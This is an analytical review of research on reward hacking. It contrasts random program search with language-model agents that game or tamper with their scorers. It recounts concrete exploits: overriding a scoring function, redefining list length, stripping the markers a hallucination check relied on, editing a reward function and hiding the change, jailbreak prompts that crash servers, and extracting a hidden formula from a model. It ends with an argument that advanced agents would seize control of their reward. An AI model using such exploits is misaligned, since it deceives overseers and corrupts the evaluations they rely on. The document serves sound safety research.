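The case shows that blind search can tamper. It also refutes the premise that tampering takes several steps, at least for a scoring process as exposed as this one. It does not refute the premise about random changes, since one program among many did the damage and most edits affected only a program's own output. It is also consistent with the premise that blind search follows only scores, because a single edit reached the files by chance, without scores guiding the search towards them.

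### How repaired programs passed their tests

The anecdotes can't show how often blind search tampers, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. This selection may exaggerate tampering, because a program that deletes the answers makes a better story than one that fits its test data too closely. Other cases of tampering may have gone unreported, because researchers usually fix such a problem and carry on, and they could easily mistake a missing file for an ordinary crash.

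Research on program repair comes closer to providing a base rate. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, rechecked the repairs that earlier papers had credited to GenProg and the related systems RSRepair and AE. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functions from a program.

| System | Defects reportedly repaired | Defects with a patch that really passed the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
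|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 repairs, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Errors in the testing scripts allowed these patches to pass. Some scripts checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and not its output. For another 16 defects, GenProg had a patch that gave the right output on the test inputs but was still wrong.

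Most of the patches that passed the tests did so by removing functionality. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, made either by removing a line or block of code or by inserting a return or exit statement. A program can lose a function that the tests hardly use and still pass. Some patches removed features that users would want, and others introduced security holes. Kali, which only deletes code, did at least as well as GenProg, so GenProg's more elaborate search added very little.

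All these ways of passing are gaming, because the scripts ran unaltered and accepted programs they should have rejected. An inserted exit statement is also gaming here, because it ended the repaired program and a separate script then read the exit code. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a similar line stopped the tests from running, which is tampering.

Of GenProg's 55 reported repairs, 53 should not have been counted, which Qi and colleagues attribute to weak tests and weak scripts. They checked whether the patches were correct but did not look for tampering. Even if a dedicated search had found no tampering among the 55, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

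In a more informative follow-up experiment, they corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had repaired incorrectly. GenProg produced no patches. A program that passed by tampering would have shown up as an accepted patch, so closing the gaming exploits did not lead this blind search to successful tampering. This is better evidence than anecdotes for the asymmetry claim as it applies to blind search, but it covers only one system, and its weight depends on how exposed the test files were and how long the runs lasted.

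Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the search failed. The first is that most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so only a full repair would raise the score, and only by one point. Lenski and colleagues' populations had the same difficulty when only the hardest operation earned energy. The second possible reason is that GenProg's edits could seldom produce a correct program. A richer set of edits could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's edits could do so for only 3 of those 20.

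Another system, Prophet, learned from a large collection of human repairs what successful patches look like, and this knowledge helped it correctly repair 14 of the same defects. Informed mutations should therefore produce more good candidates, as well as more that cheat in clever ways.

### When a language model writes the mutations

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the evolutionary loop but has a language model write the mutations. The model reads some of the best programs so far, together with the user's advice, and writes a changed version. A fixed evaluation program then runs and scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports applying the system to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its language model, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions.

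AlphaEvolve often runs one search inside another. The language model writes a search procedure, which then has perhaps 100 seconds to find the best mathematical object it can, and may try millions of them. The outer search is informed, but the inner one may be nearly random. One of the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues report involves problems that require a function to be positive everywhere. A program can check only a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve exploited such checks. This is gaming, and either search could have found it, the inner one simply by adjusting numbers.

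The inner search is much less likely to have produced an exploit that a mathematician described in a later study. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One reported that a program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". An evaluation function that checks the length of such a list gets whatever value the candidate's code returns.

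AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but this exploit worked without doing so. Like METR's always-equal object, the list replaced one of the scorer's operations with the candidate's code, so it tampered with the scorer's execution. The program had to define a type that behaves like a list, change how that type reports its length, and return an instance of it where the scorer expected an ordinary list. None of these steps helps without the others, but a language model that knows the programming language can write all of them in one mutation.

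Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. Hacks still appeared even though a second AI agent checked the design of each experiment for known loopholes before the experiment started. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews and discussion logs, so it gives examples of hacks but doesn't show how often they occur.

#### A search that diagnosed its own score

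In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve, a search that uses language models to write its mutations, worked out why its score was low. It had to write a program that questions three guards, played by cheap language models, and then opens one of three doors, the best of which hides \$110. Within minutes AlphaEvolve had a strategy that should have won the \$110 every time, but it averaged only \$83 because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions.

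AlphaEvolve reasoned in writing that results were limited by how well the guards understood the questions, not by the logic of the strategy. It then reworded the questions, which raised the average to \$94. It also proposed *prompt injection*, meaning text designed to override a model's instructions. Rewording the questions was a legitimate improvement, but an injection would fall under the disputed case of text addressed to a judge, because the guards' replies helped determine the score.

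Blind search could also have moved gradually towards clearer wording, since each improvement earned more money, but it could not have explained the shortfall and then proposed an injection based on that explanation. The fourth premise describes this process, in which a model of how scoring works leads to an exploit before the exploit has improved any score.

In a related game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to send simple questions about it to a cheap language model. The model had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. The programs again copied the answer, this time by phrasing questions so that the model repeated the formula in its reply. Among the best programs, selection then favored those that extracted the formula quickly.

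#### Prompts that crashed the server

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve for two tasks. One was to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and its main problem was noise. The same design can score better or worse depending on its random starting values, so part of the early improvement probably came from keeping lucky runs. The developers averaged out some of this luck by using several starting values for each design.

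The reward hacking occurred in the other task, which was to evolve *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the scorer counted a missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues largely solved the problem by counting missing responses as failures.

This exploit is almost the same as the one in the tic-tac-toe class. In both, an oversized input crashed another program, and the rule counted the lack of a response as a win. Both are gaming if the crashed program was the target and not part of the scorer, and a better rule removes the reward in both. Random mutation found the 1997 version, so the 2026 version isn't evidence that a language model was needed.

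#### Removing the markers that a check relied on

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own program. The system scores each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. The agent ran on a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the record of its past work grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command with an imaginary result, such as a list of passed tests that it had never run.

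The researchers used the system to try to fix this fault. The agent's program added special markers to its record of each real tool use. A separate check searched the language model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. Versions that passed could earn further credit for using tools every time they called the model, up to a total score of 2.

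In a run of 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped recording the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them, so the check could no longer detect the results that the language model was still inventing.

This was clearly input tampering, because the designers relied on the markers and had told the agent to leave them alone.

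It is less clear whether the language model meant to target the check. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the check's code from the agent, and the agent's comment beside its change gives a harmless purpose, to replace text markers with a more structured record. The change may have been meant to tidy the code, happened to disable the check, and then survived because it scored well. A random mutation would tamper in the same way, so an edit written by a language model wasn't necessarily aimed at the scorer.

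#### Sakana's skipped correctness check

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined evolution with language models to write faster programs for graphics chips. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times, but *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts couldn't reproduce them. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A Twitter user who examined some of the programs had exposed the problem, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

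If the programs prevented the check from working, they tampered with the scorer's execution. If they only picked up correct results that the evaluation code had left in memory, they copied the answer key, as o3 did in METR's kernel task. In either case, the exploit depended on how the evaluation code used memory, which is part of the implementation, not the scoring rule.

### How close this comes to a controlled comparison

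Among the random-mutation cases above, only deleting the files is clearly tampering. Model-written mutations produced the redefined length, the missing markers and probably Sakana's skipped check, all in reports published between February 2025 and May 2026. The asymmetry claim predicts this pattern, but the two groups of experiments are up to three decades apart and differ in many ways besides the source of their mutations.

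The systems also differed in what their candidates could do. GenProg repaired programs in C, which has no simple way to give an object its own meaning of "length". AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs in Python, where this takes only a few lines. A random search over Python programs could in principle have found the exploit, but even a very capable model could not have used it by adjusting the joints of Sims's creatures.

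Recent environments also give an optimizer much more to read and use. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), language models improve the software around another model. They can run commands, search the web, and inspect the other model's past runs, the expected answers and the validation scores. They need this access to diagnose failures, but it also gives them ways to cheat that GenProg never had. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), Atinafu and Cohen studied language-model agents without evolution. They saw attempts to tamper with the evaluator in about half of all runs, and none from the same models once the researchers had locked it.

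Developers also look harder for cheating now. AlphaEvolve's interface lets a second agent review experiments for loopholes, and outsiders closely examined Sakana's programs within days of the announcement. By contrast, several papers had analysed GenProg's patches before Qi and colleagues systematically checked whether they were correct. Some tampering by random search may have gone unnoticed in the same way.

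Comparisons within a single system avoid some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues report that their system hacked its objective more often when the agent could see the hallucination check's code. The language model and the task were the same, so this comes close to testing how knowledge of the scorer affects hacking. However, they give no counts and don't separate gaming from tampering.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, varied the language model instead. Their system, Vesper, starts a coding agent for each mutation. The agent can read the files, run the evaluation and correct its own work before it submits a candidate. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. People had reached a sum of 2.634, and AlphaEvolve had reached about 2.636.

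Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper with a strong model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and a cheaper one, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. In some runs, another agent reviewed each candidate and rejected those that exploited the evaluation. They also tested OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve that gets each mutation from a single request to the model, which has no access to the files. Every run had a budget of 40 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The candidate counts and highest scores below come from runs without the reviewer.

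| System | Model | Candidates per run | Highest recorded score | Share rejected as hacks in runs with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper | GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | over 10 billion | 7.8% |
| Vesper | GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 110 | 2.636 | 0% |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 2.541 | not tested |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 1,487 | 2.481 | not tested |

A score over 10 billion is impossible. No circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, so the radii of 26 circles cannot add up to more than 13, even if the circles overlap. When the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the reviewer rejected 16.6 percent of the stronger model's candidates and still none of the cheaper model's.

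The cheaper model produced far fewer candidates, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The model produced 101 candidates per run with the reviewer running, and at the stronger model's rate of 7.8 percent, about 8 would have been hacks. The reviewer ran on the cheaper model and may have missed some hacks. But none of the cheaper model's runs without the reviewer recorded an impossible score either.

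OpenEvolve never recorded an impossible score, even with the same strong model and more than three times as many candidates. It may have produced smaller hacks that its highest score doesn't reveal. Still, the contrast suggests that a capable model is a greater threat to a metric when it can read the evaluation code, try an idea and see the result. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show which kind of access mattered.

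Vesper's hack rate also doesn't distinguish candidates that exploit the scoring formula from those that change the evaluation code. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the testing of language models, warns against counting exploitation of tests together with manipulation of the environment they run in. It asks researchers to report whether a model could inspect the scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they judged what counted as an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole. Ishibashi and colleagues made only two runs of each setup.

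Vesper and OpenEvolve also lack a counterpart that mutates programs at random. Researchers could add one by making random edits to the same circle-packing program, with the same file permissions and evaluator, and scoring as many candidates as the language models produced. If they then closed each gaming exploit as it appeared, as Qi and colleagues did for GenProg, they could see which searches went on to tamper.

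## What language models do when they know how they are scored

A language-model agent usually has far more information about its scorer than a random search has. It may have read the scoring code, seen descriptions of common exploits in its training data, or guessed from the task what a grader will check. Since 2024, researchers have varied each of these in experiments that help show whether such knowledge makes tampering more likely, as the asymmetry claim implies, or mostly makes agents better at gaming the metric.

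### Reading the scoring function

METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 suggest that a model cheats more when it can read the scoring code. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. These rates come from an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released one.

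On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try.

o3 could also change how the scoring code ran. In a task based on programming contests, it replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reported success. The first replacement clashed with the scoring code, which expected a function that delivers its result after a wait. o3 worked out the cause and rewrote the replacement to fit. This was tampering, and it depended on knowing the implementation. A blind search would have learned only that the attempt had failed.

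o3 often knew that its designers would object. After it had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

METR gives two other possible explanations for the gap between the task sets. RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and they use different *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* partly tests the first explanation. It has standard and hard versions of the same tasks, with the same exploits available in both, but the hard versions take more work to complete honestly. o3 cheated on 11.8 percent of the standard versions and 19.6 percent of the hard ones. For the 11 models that cheated on the standard versions, the rate was 1.6 to 6.5 times as high on the hard ones.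 Difficulty matters, but these increases are far smaller than the 43-fold gap between the task sets. The difference in difficulty may be larger between HCAST and RE-Bench than between the standard and hard versions.

The way METR looked for cheating may also have widened the gap. Its staff read every o3 run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where unusually high scores had revealed cheating. For HCAST, they used a language model to pick out suspicious runs and reviewed only those. They tried both searching for high scores and using the language model on another model's runs, and each method missed cheating that the other caught.

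HCAST also caps scores at 1, and many of its tasks are pass or fail, so an honest solution can already earn the maximum. But on RE-Bench, a cheating solution can score far above any honest one.

Other evidence on visibility is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' self-modifying agent cheated more often when it could see the check's code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found something closer to the opposite. It links tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and cheating rose sharply in chains of five, the shortest to include a step that the agent can't verify for itself because the grader uses hidden data. Longer chains are also harder, so this doesn't isolate the effect of visibility any better than METR's comparison does.

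### Tampering that no score had rewarded

An older experiment kept the scoring code visible and varied the model's training instead. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a series of training environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the earliest, a model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look complete. In the last, it had access to a version of its own code and could edit the function that computed its reward.

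The series runs from gaming to tampering. Flattering a rater is gaming, since it doesn't change how the rater judges. Falsifying a checklist is closer to input tampering, since it corrupts information that someone relies on. Rewriting the reward function is tampering by any definition.

The researchers never trained the model in the last environment, yet it changed its reward function there in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also altered a file to hide the change. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases.

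The 45 cases partly support the premise that a language model's understanding of how it is scored can take the place of scores it never received. No score in that environment had ever favored tampering, but earlier environments had rewarded the model for cheating in other ways, and what it learned from those rewards was general enough to carry over to a new target. When the researchers trained the model not to flatter users, it tampered much less often but didn't stop.

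The comparison model's record also shows that access to the reward code alone was not enough to produce tampering. Other conditions favored tampering too, since the researchers told their models that they were in training and gave them a hidden scratchpad for planning. The models are also now more than two years old, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

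### Telling a model which exploits exist

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known loopholes. They found that models that learned to exploit the loopholes also misbehaved in unrelated situations. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the researchers gave the models information about the possible hacks. In one version they described the hacks in the prompt. In the other, they first trained the models on *synthetic documents*, such as invented news articles and research papers, that explained the hacks.

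Either way, the model knew about the exploits before it earned any reward for using them, so the experiment can't show how long it would have taken to find them by trial and error alone. Researchers might supply the knowledge because an exploit the model rarely proposes may never come up in training. If a model proposes an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of 10,000 attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of producing even one example to reinforce. If a hint raises the rate to one in 100, the run will produce about 100 examples.

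Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Their coding tasks could be hacked in three ways. At least one was tampering, because it used a settings file that the testing software loads.

| How the model learned about the hacks | Olmo 3 models | GPT-OSS models |
|---|---|---|
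| Description in the prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| About 70,000 synthetic documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, but under most training settings the models learned to use them anyway. Separate tests confirmed that the documents had taught the models about the hacks, so the GPT-OSS models already knew about them but didn't learn to use them until the prompt also mentioned them. A model reads the prompt on every attempt, but it has to recall what it learned from a document. The Olmo models received the documents before any training as assistants, while the GPT-OSS models were already finished products, so the documents may not explain the whole difference between the two families.

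*Shallow Beliefs* combined the two sources of knowledge in a similar experiment with a Llama model. All runs included hints in the prompts, and some started from a model already trained on about 56,000 documents about reward hacking. Nearly every run with those documents was hacking after 10 to 15 training steps, sooner and more reliably than runs without them. But the documents also presented reward hacking as acceptable, to test whether this would prevent wider misbehavior, so the faster learning may have come from the facts, the approval, or both.

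It is less clear what models do without such help. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits are gaming, such as adding a particular comment that a badly written checker accepts, and others are tampering, such as changing the inputs from which the checker will calculate the right answers. The problem descriptions contained clues to the exploits, written to look like ordinary specifications or error messages. Qwen 3 models trained on these problems were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. Even the slow increase in measured hacking was an overstatement, because some of the apparent hacks were honest attempts that were faulty but passed weak tests.

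Reinforcement learning did lead to tampering in another case. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded two models for passing unit tests without supervising how they did it. Both learned to edit the test files. One was gpt-oss-120b, which had failed to learn Golechha and colleagues' three hacks from documents. Whether a model learns to hack therefore depends on the tasks and the exploits available as well as the model.

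A language model trained on millions of programs has already learned what a test file is and what editing it would do, so none of these experiments involved blind search, even where the model received no hints. The hints changed how often models proposed an exploit that most of them could have described if asked.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

A model might shape its work to suit its grader even if it knows of no specific exploits. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want. Researchers can tell the two apart only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

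The researchers taught the model about the disagreement through *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on invented articles, memos and manuals written as though some claim were true. They didn't state the disagreement in the prompt because a capable model may not believe such a statement, or may recognize it as a test and act as it thinks the testers would like. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, never how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

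One set of documents turned out not to be enough. When a model learned that one authority preferred a certain style of code, it often concluded that everyone else preferred it too. A model that then adopted the style might have been trying to please its users. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the documents *contrastive*. They trained two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and a rival authority $D$, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. In the other copy's documents the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the measure is

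$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader, whichever side the grader takes, and a negative gap means that it follows the rival authority.

The first tests used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training. These came from a run that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

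They then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In this test the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without breaking that promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, whereas in the other copy's documents the grader rewarded honesty. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

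| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed the same pattern.

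The documents may have had side effects. Both early copies broke their promise much less often than the checkpoint had before it saw any documents, perhaps because training on so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. Small differences in how convincingly the documents described each authority could also favor one of them. These flaws can't easily explain why the gap grew so much, since both checkpoints learned from the same documents. A more serious limit is that the growth comes from a single training run of one model.

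As a further check, Højmark and colleagues gave Redwood's two reward hackers documents about coding style that never mentioned editing tests. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to edit tests. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

#### Why following the grader is not tampering

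A model can respond to how it is graded without tampering with the grader. One model broke its promise not to use a certain tool and edited the code it was supposed to fix with it, but the grader's tests still ran as written. The model earned its score unless the score was supposed to reflect honest work as well as working code, in which case the model gamed it.

A model that follows its grader has a reason to tamper, but it would also need to know which files or functions produce the score and be able to change them. If the grader is accurate and well protected, such a model scores highest by doing good work. A model can also tamper without following its grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" wherever it finds them. It would disable part of its scorer out of habit, even if it had no idea what a grader was.

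On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for the grading code or opened it in up to a third of samples. In one case, a checkpoint found a file that checked submissions for a particular text-handling pattern and added the pattern to a program that didn't need it. In another, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user. Both are gaming, because the model used what it had learned about the grading rule to satisfy it. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often such things happen.

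Some models also seem to represent their grader internally without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, increasingly so as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so part of that reward had depended on the representation.

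The contrastive experiment is the clearest evidence that a belief about a scorer can change a model's behavior before any score does. After the models had read the documents, the researchers gave no reward for single quotation marks or broken promises, yet the models' behavior still moved towards what they believed the grader rewarded. This is how informed search should work under the asymmetry claim. But the documents described what the grader rewards, not how its code runs, so the experiment supports the claim more directly for gaming than for tampering.

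### Counting each kind of exploit

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a test built from 154 difficult programming problems that allows both gaming and tampering, so the two can be compared. For each problem, an agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases with their expected answers, and the script that ran the tests. The agent could read, edit and run all four, so it had nearly complete knowledge of the visible tests and full control over them. Gabor and colleagues also kept some test cases hidden and didn't tell the agents about them.

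Nine of the problems were ambiguous. In most, several answers were correct but the tests accepted only one, and in some the accepted answer was arbitrary, so an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. The table counts what three commercial coding agents did. "Hardcoded" means the agent wrote the answers to particular test cases into its program or had the program read them from the test file.

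| Agent | Hardcoded, 145 clear problems | Edited tests, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems | Edited tests, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The agents hardcoded answers 13 times in 462 runs and edited the tests once. In that case, Gemini changed the test script and removed its time limit after deciding that the script handled input and output badly. Its solution also passed the original script, so the edit did not change the result. In several other runs, Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had passed. The researchers think it had learned to delete files it no longer needed.

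Missed cases probably don't explain the lack of tampering, because a program flagged every change to the test files. Some of the 13 hardcoding cases were copying from the answer key rather than gaming, and not all 13 worked. Claude hardcoded only a few answers at a time, and it still failed the visible tests in two of its three attempts on clear problems.

The ambiguous problems are the most informative, since an agent had to cheat to be confident of passing. The agents knew where the tests were and could have edited them in a step or two, but they hardcoded answers nine times and never edited the tests. This is far from the 99 percent tampering calculated earlier for a search whose knowledge helps only with tampering. In *EvilGenie*, the test file also contained the answers, so reading it made gaming as easy as tampering.

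Agents edited tests much more often in *ImpossibleBench*, although its prompt told them not to. Gabor and colleagues suggest that changing a test makes more sense when the test is plainly wrong than when it is merely too strict. An agent may regard such an edit as a correction, so the choice between gaming and tampering depends partly on which looks more like ordinary programming.

The sample has only 13 exploits, so tampering could still make up as much as about 20 percent of the agents' cheating. The agents also had just ten minutes for each problem. In a 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but didn't sort these models' exploits by kind.

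*Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 models and longer tasks, such as cleaning data, training a small model on it and reporting the results. The agents could read files near the task, including some of the checking code. Faking or skipping required steps was the largest category of exploits, at 31 percent. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and noticed that it never loaded the trained model. The agent then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures, and the script accepted it. This was gaming rather than tampering because the script ran as written.

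Another 24 percent of exploits involved finding answers in nearby files. An o3 run that had to search a large log found an index that listed the answers and copied them, taking two steps instead of about eight. These were the two most common categories, so tampering can't have exceeded 24 percent. This agrees with *EvilGenie*, though the longer tasks did produce some tampering. One agent reasoned that it could improve its reported speedup by changing the number of repetitions, which would be "simpler and more reliable" than writing a faster program.

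Tampering was also concentrated in certain models. It was the most common kind of exploit for o3 and the second most common for o1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each of these models had extensive reinforcement learning and cheated in at least 6.8 percent of runs. The four models that cheated in some runs, but less than 1 percent, mostly copied answers they came across.

Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the same base model. V3 was trained mainly on examples and cheated in 0.6 percent of runs, mostly by copying. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning and cheated in 13.9 percent, mostly by faking steps and tampering. Both could read and change the same files, so the difference must come from their later training, though that training differed in other ways besides reinforcement learning.

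These counts support a weaker version of the asymmetry claim. Language models do tamper, sometimes in several coordinated steps, but when a scorer is open to both kinds of exploit, they more often game it or copy its answers.

### When the model of the scorer is wrong

An agent acts on what it believes about the scorer, and that belief may be false. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI put great effort into learning how the test's scorer worked because they wrongly believed that it made a particular check.

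A false belief about the scorer can therefore guide a search as strongly as a true one. The o3 checkpoints that broke their promises were also acting on false information, because Højmark and colleagues had invented the grader's preferences. The model also acted on a false assumption when it wrote code to read contest answers that nobody had stored. Blind search can't make this mistake, because it keeps only the changes that the real scorer rewards. An informed agent may do a lot of work before it learns from a score that it was wrong, and on a single task it may never see a score.

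Such errors can protect a metric, because the agent targets the wrong thing, but they can also lead it to interfere with systems that had no effect on its score. A list of the parts that produce the score is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will target.

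## Why being able to tamper is not the same as tampering

An agent can have the knowledge and access it needs to tamper and still leave its scorer alone, as the comparison model in Anthropic's experiment did. Researchers disagree about whether much more capable systems would also refrain. Some argue that an advanced agent that maximizes reward would take control of the reward. Others reply that training with rewards seldom produces an agent whose goal is reward.

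### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced reward-maximizing agent would interfere with the way people provide its reward. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the argument on the technology site The Decoder by imagining a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera records.

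The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then be the number on the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis. From then on it will try to control what the camera sees.

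The test must end this way because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. The designers meant the number as a message about the world, but as Cohen and colleagues point out, no observation can refute the idea that they cared about the message itself. Covering the camera is input tampering, and the agent has a reason to do it even though the box is a perfect metric.

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions one at a time:

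1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward tracks the physical signal.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and costs little whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
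6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give a reward-maximizing agent a reason to run the test and act on the result. The last two concern whether it could keep control of its reward against people who wanted to stop it. Cohen and Hutter think it could, and think it would then compete with humanity for all available energy, since it could always use more energy to make the camera a little safer.

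Cohen accepts that some agents would violate the third assumption. An agent that has only seen chess boards can explain its rewards simply, by assuming that the world is a chess board and that winning brings reward. The rival explanation has to include a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen also notes that designers can give a chess program the rules, so it doesn't have to guess how its moves affect the game. Nobody can write down such rules for the real world. An agent that works there has to model physical objects anyway, including the camera.

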